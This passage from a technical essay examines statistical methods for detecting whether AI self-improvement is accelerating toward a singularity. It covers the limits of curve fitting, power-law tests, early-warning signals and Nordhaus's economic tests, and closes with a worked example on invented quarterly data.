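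The answer depends on ℓ, the rise in the logarithm of the rate per improvement. If each improvement raises capability by a fraction h, then ℓ = (λ − β)·ln(1 + h). The number of improvements needed follows in four steps:

- After k improvements, the log rate has risen by kℓ, so the next wait is shorter by a factor of e^(kℓ) on average.
- The random variation in a single wait is as large as the average wait. One wait therefore gives only weak evidence, in proportion to (kℓ)².
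- Over n waits, the evidence adds up to about ℓ²n³/3.
- For a 5% error rate, this total must reach about 10.8, so n is about 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3).

Most of the evidence comes late. Because the total grows as n³, the second half of the record contains seven-eighths of it.

With λ − β = 0.39 and software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months at the start, large and small improvements give very different results:

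| | Each improvement doubles capability | Each improvement adds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| Improvements needed | 9 | about 45 |
| Average time until the decision | 17 months | 10 months |
| Gain in capability by then | 512-fold | 9-fold |
| Pace of progress by then | 11 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| Share of the expected time to the singularity still left | under 9% | 42% |

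The first column uses the exact figure of nine from Li and colleagues, because the formula is accurate only for small ℓ. The second column uses the formula. The observer has an average of 1.7 months left in the first case and about seven in the second.

Smaller improvements make detection faster, even though the observer needs more of them. If the improvement size ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements, but they arrive eight times as often, so detection takes half as long.

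Acceleration is much harder to detect near the threshold. If λ − β is 0.1 and each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about 19 doublings, a gain of about 500,000 times, to tell that progress is accelerating. Progress might well reach physical limits before then.

### What a real observer doesn't know

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the starting rate. Without that knowledge, a run of short waits might only mean that the steady rate was higher than expected, so the observer has to rely on the trend within the record. This leaves about a quarter of the evidence. The observer then needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, by a calculation that Li and colleagues have not fully proved. In the table's two cases, that means about 14 doublings, with 2% of the expected time left, or about 71 small improvements, with 26% left.

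The observer also knows how large ℓ would be if progress were accelerating. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed amount of data would be enough, because a sufficiently slow acceleration looks the same as none. To make a test useful, its designer therefore has to specify the smallest acceleration it should detect.

The 5% error rate applies only if the observer tests once and acceleration starts with the first improvement on record, as the model assumes. If acceleration could start at any time, the observer would have to search for the start, which makes false alarms more likely, as it did in Epoch AI's search for a breakpoint. Repeating the test after every new improvement also makes false alarms more likely.

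Real observers see new models that each combine many improvements, rather than the individual improvements, and benchmark scores add errors of their own. A test that uses only this coarser record can't do better than the ideal observer. Other information could help, such as a laboratory's records of how much research its AI systems do.

### When the early data contain no signal

More data helps only if the process has already begun to change. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes human engineers improving AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches their own ability. Data from before that point would reflect only the constant rate. AI then takes over the work, and its growth follows the p = 2 hyperbola.

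In Kendiukhov's example, AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles in ability every 18 months for ten years, then reaches a singularity a little over two years later. Perfect measurements throughout those ten years would show only exponential growth. The same measurements would fit equally well if humans had started a thousand times ahead, in which case the takeover would come five years later. Kendiukhov hopes the change would be gradual, with AI speeding up its own development before it matches people. Partial automation in today's laboratories makes that more plausible, but a forecaster still needs evidence about how the speed-up depends on AI's ability.

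Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show the same problem for a curve that levels off. Suppose growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half of some ceiling, and then slows. Curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 are then identical until they reach 1, so even infinitely many perfect readings below that point couldn't distinguish them. An ordinary logistic curve starts slowing from the beginning, so in principle three perfect readings determine its ceiling. But this works only if the curve is logistic, and the early data may contain no evidence that it is.

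### Simulation and recovery

Before trusting a fit, a forecaster can test the method on artificial data. The forecaster generates data from a known curve, adds errors as large as the real ones, fits every candidate curve, and repeats this many times. The share of trials in which the method selects the correct curve shows how far to trust its selection on the real data. Ho and colleagues ran this kind of check with simulated benchmark scores.

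Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, compared 29 growth curves on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of possible curves than the single best one, so they recommended combining forecasts.

The same method can test a single parameter, such as the ceiling of a logistic curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, made about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the readings cover at least half of the curve and each is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gave the same margin with 95% confidence. The estimate becomes more precise when the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) uses data covering 85% of the curve for American crude oil from conventional extraction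 and puts the error in the ceiling at 2.8%.

The inflection point is halfway up the curve, and forecasters usually want to estimate the ceiling before then. In a rough calculation with ten evenly spaced readings, the uncertainty in the ceiling more than doubles if the readings stop at about a quarter of the ceiling instead of half, and more than doubles again if they stop at about an eighth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also finds an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data come from the early and middle parts of the curve. The ceiling is still identifiable in theory, but the range is too wide to be much use.

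Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five readings before the inflection point, with a typical error of 0.05. That error is larger than the true values of the first three readings. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. When they supplied the correct growth rate, the average estimate was 1.04.

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the process helps, which is surely right, but the averages make the method look better than it is. Before seeing any data, the method assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range is 1.00, the true ceiling, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been exactly right. Repeating the test with a true ceiling of, say, 1.8 would show how much the readings contribute. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger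 than the averages suggest.

Fitted curves also tend to level off too early and too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting programs make the curve level off as early and as low as the data allow. Modis, who reports having made at least 15,000 such fits, tries several weightings of the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits tend to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They cite a July 2020 forecast of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Little more than a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

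Ge and colleagues' logistic fit to METR's time horizons followed this pattern closely, with an inflection point shortly before the end of the data and a ceiling at most about twice the last horizon. The fit may still be right, but a logistic fit would often give a similar result even if the real ceiling were far higher or there were none.

### Tests for power laws

Claims of a universal law often rest on a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which is how a power law appears. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a stricter test for data on sizes, such as the populations of cities or the intensities of earthquakes. In a power law, the probability of a size x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum size. The test has three steps:

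1. Estimate the minimum size and the exponent α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the data most probable. With n sizes above the minimum, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted law and measure how far each one strays from it. If more than 10% stray further than the real data do, the power law is plausible.
3. Compare the power law with rivals, such as an exponential or a log-normal distribution, by how probable each makes the data.

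A simulation shows why fitting a straight line isn't enough to identify a power law. For 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 2.5, fitting a line to the logarithm of a histogram gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50. A statistical test was also run on 24 real datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. It ruled out a power law for some and found others consistent with one.

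A small dataset may pass the second step only because it is small. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) explains that a false power law becomes easier to reject as the sample grows. With 15 values and an α of 2.5, the standard error is about 0.4, so the data are compatible with very different laws. In the third step, *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) treats the comparison as inconclusive if two distributions make the data about equally probable, even if one scores slightly higher.

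The formulas assume independent values. Each AI model builds on the last, so the formulas don't apply directly to AI scores over time. The three steps still apply if the forecaster uses a suitable model of the errors. Many published fits to AI progress include only the first step.

### Warning signs before a transition

Researchers in ecology and climate science have looked for warnings of a threshold in a system's fluctuations rather than its trend. Some systems, such as a lake or a fish population, return to a stable state after a small disturbance. As they approach a point where that state disappears, they return more slowly, so the effects of disturbances accumulate and the variance rises.

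Suppose a fraction φ of each deviation remains at the next reading. The variance is then proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time a disturbance takes to shrink by half rises from one reading to almost seven, and the variance grows about fourfold.

A short record produces many false alarms. In 20 independent readings of a system that isn't changing, the variance of the last ten will be at least twice that of the first ten about 16% of the time. If one system in 20 is approaching a transition, and this warning appears in 80% of those systems, only about one warning in five is correct.

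Studies of past collapses can hide this problem because they include only systems that collapsed. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold but could still collapse by chance. Those that did often showed the supposed warning signs, because a run of bad luck looks like slow recovery. Anyone who looks for warnings before famous jumps in AI test scores is selecting cases in the same way, and would need to examine as many abilities that never jumped.

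The theory may not fit a software intelligence explosion. In one simple version of Jones's equation, human research effort grows at a rate n, and AI multiplies that effort by A^φ, where φ is now the strength of the feedback. The growth rate of software then settles at λn/(β − λφ), which rises without limit as φ approaches the threshold β/λ. But after a small disturbance, the growth rate returns to that value at speed λn, no matter how close φ is to the threshold. Recovery speed therefore doesn't indicate that the threshold is near, and an observer would do better to watch the growth rate itself.

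Another proposed signal is log-periodic oscillation, a ripple in the trend that gets faster as the end date approaches. The physicist Didier Sornette has looked for such patterns before stock-market crashes. Ripples occur in the model by Li and colleagues because each improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor. But if each improvement doubles capability, the ripples are only about three parts in a thousand trillion. They reach 11% only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast. The calculation also measures time backwards from the singularity, whose date an observer wouldn't know.

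### Nordhaus's tests of an economic singularity

In a 2015 study, the economist William Nordhaus tested multiple predictions instead of extrapolating one curve. He worked out what else should change if computers and other capital were about to take over from labour and set off explosive growth. If capital can replace workers easily enough, its share of national income should rise as it becomes more abundant, and productivity should grow faster and faster. If either doesn't happen, that is evidence against the theory. According to Kendiukhov, the results mostly suggested that a singularity was not near. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

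It is harder for a wrong model to pass these tests than to fit a curve, because a forecaster can't choose one flexible shape that suits every quantity at once. But the tests can be slow to show a change. In a standard model of production, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ = 1.25 and capital per worker growing by 2% a year, capital's share takes about 11 years to rise from 35% to 36%. With growth of 20% a year, it takes about one year. National accounts could therefore show little change in the early stages and then change quickly.

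The data behind both versions also predate the wide use of language models. The results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way at that time. They are much weaker evidence about a software explosion, which could begin inside a few companies before it visibly affected wages or national productivity. Equivalent tests for a software explosion would use measurements from inside those companies, such as the time between successive systems or the progress made with fixed computing power.

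### A procedure, tried on seven readings

Suppose a laboratory counts how many research tasks its AI system completes per day, once a quarter, with a typical error of 10%. These invented readings come from the first seven quarters:

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 11 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 27 |

A forecaster fits a hyperbola and announces that the system has passed a threshold of self-improvement, with a singularity just before quarter 10. A reader could check the claim in this order:

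1. **Turn the claim into predictions that can fail.** The fitted curve is 102/(9.85 − t). It predicts 36 tasks per day in quarter 7 and 55 in quarter 8.

2. **Fit simpler rivals in the same way.** An exponential fitted to the same logarithms grows by 16% a quarter. The hyperbola's squared error is only a quarter as large, and BIC favours it by ten points, which forecasters usually count as very strong evidence. But the hyperbola misses the readings by only about 3%, although their known error is 10%, so part of the close fit must be luck. BIC in its usual form estimates the error from the fit and so rewards that luck. With the known error of 10%, the readings are only about three times as probable under the hyperbola.

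3. **Simulate both curves.** With seven readings and 10% errors, the correct curve wins only about 70% of the time by a rough calculation, and guessing would give 50%. If growth were really exponential, the hyperbola would still win by this much in about 6% of datasets.

4. **Count what the forecaster tried.** If the forecaster looked at four unrelated measures and published the one that curved most, the chance of at least one such false result rises from 6% to about 22%.

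5. **Wait for new readings.** Suppose the next two are 30 and 34, well below the predictions. If the forecaster refits the hyperbola, the singularity moves to quarter 11.3, and the exponential now fits better. The nine readings are still only about twice as probable under the exponential, so the hyperbola remains possible, but the original date has failed.

6. **Test the mechanism on other data.** If the laboratory's computing power also grew by 16% a quarter, that could explain the growth without any self-improvement. The laboratory could hold computing power fixed for a while and see whether the system still improved faster with each new version.

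7. **Forecast with every curve that is left.** For quarter 10, the exponential gives 47 tasks per day and the refitted hyperbola gives 96. Until better evidence rules one of them out, the forecast has to include both.
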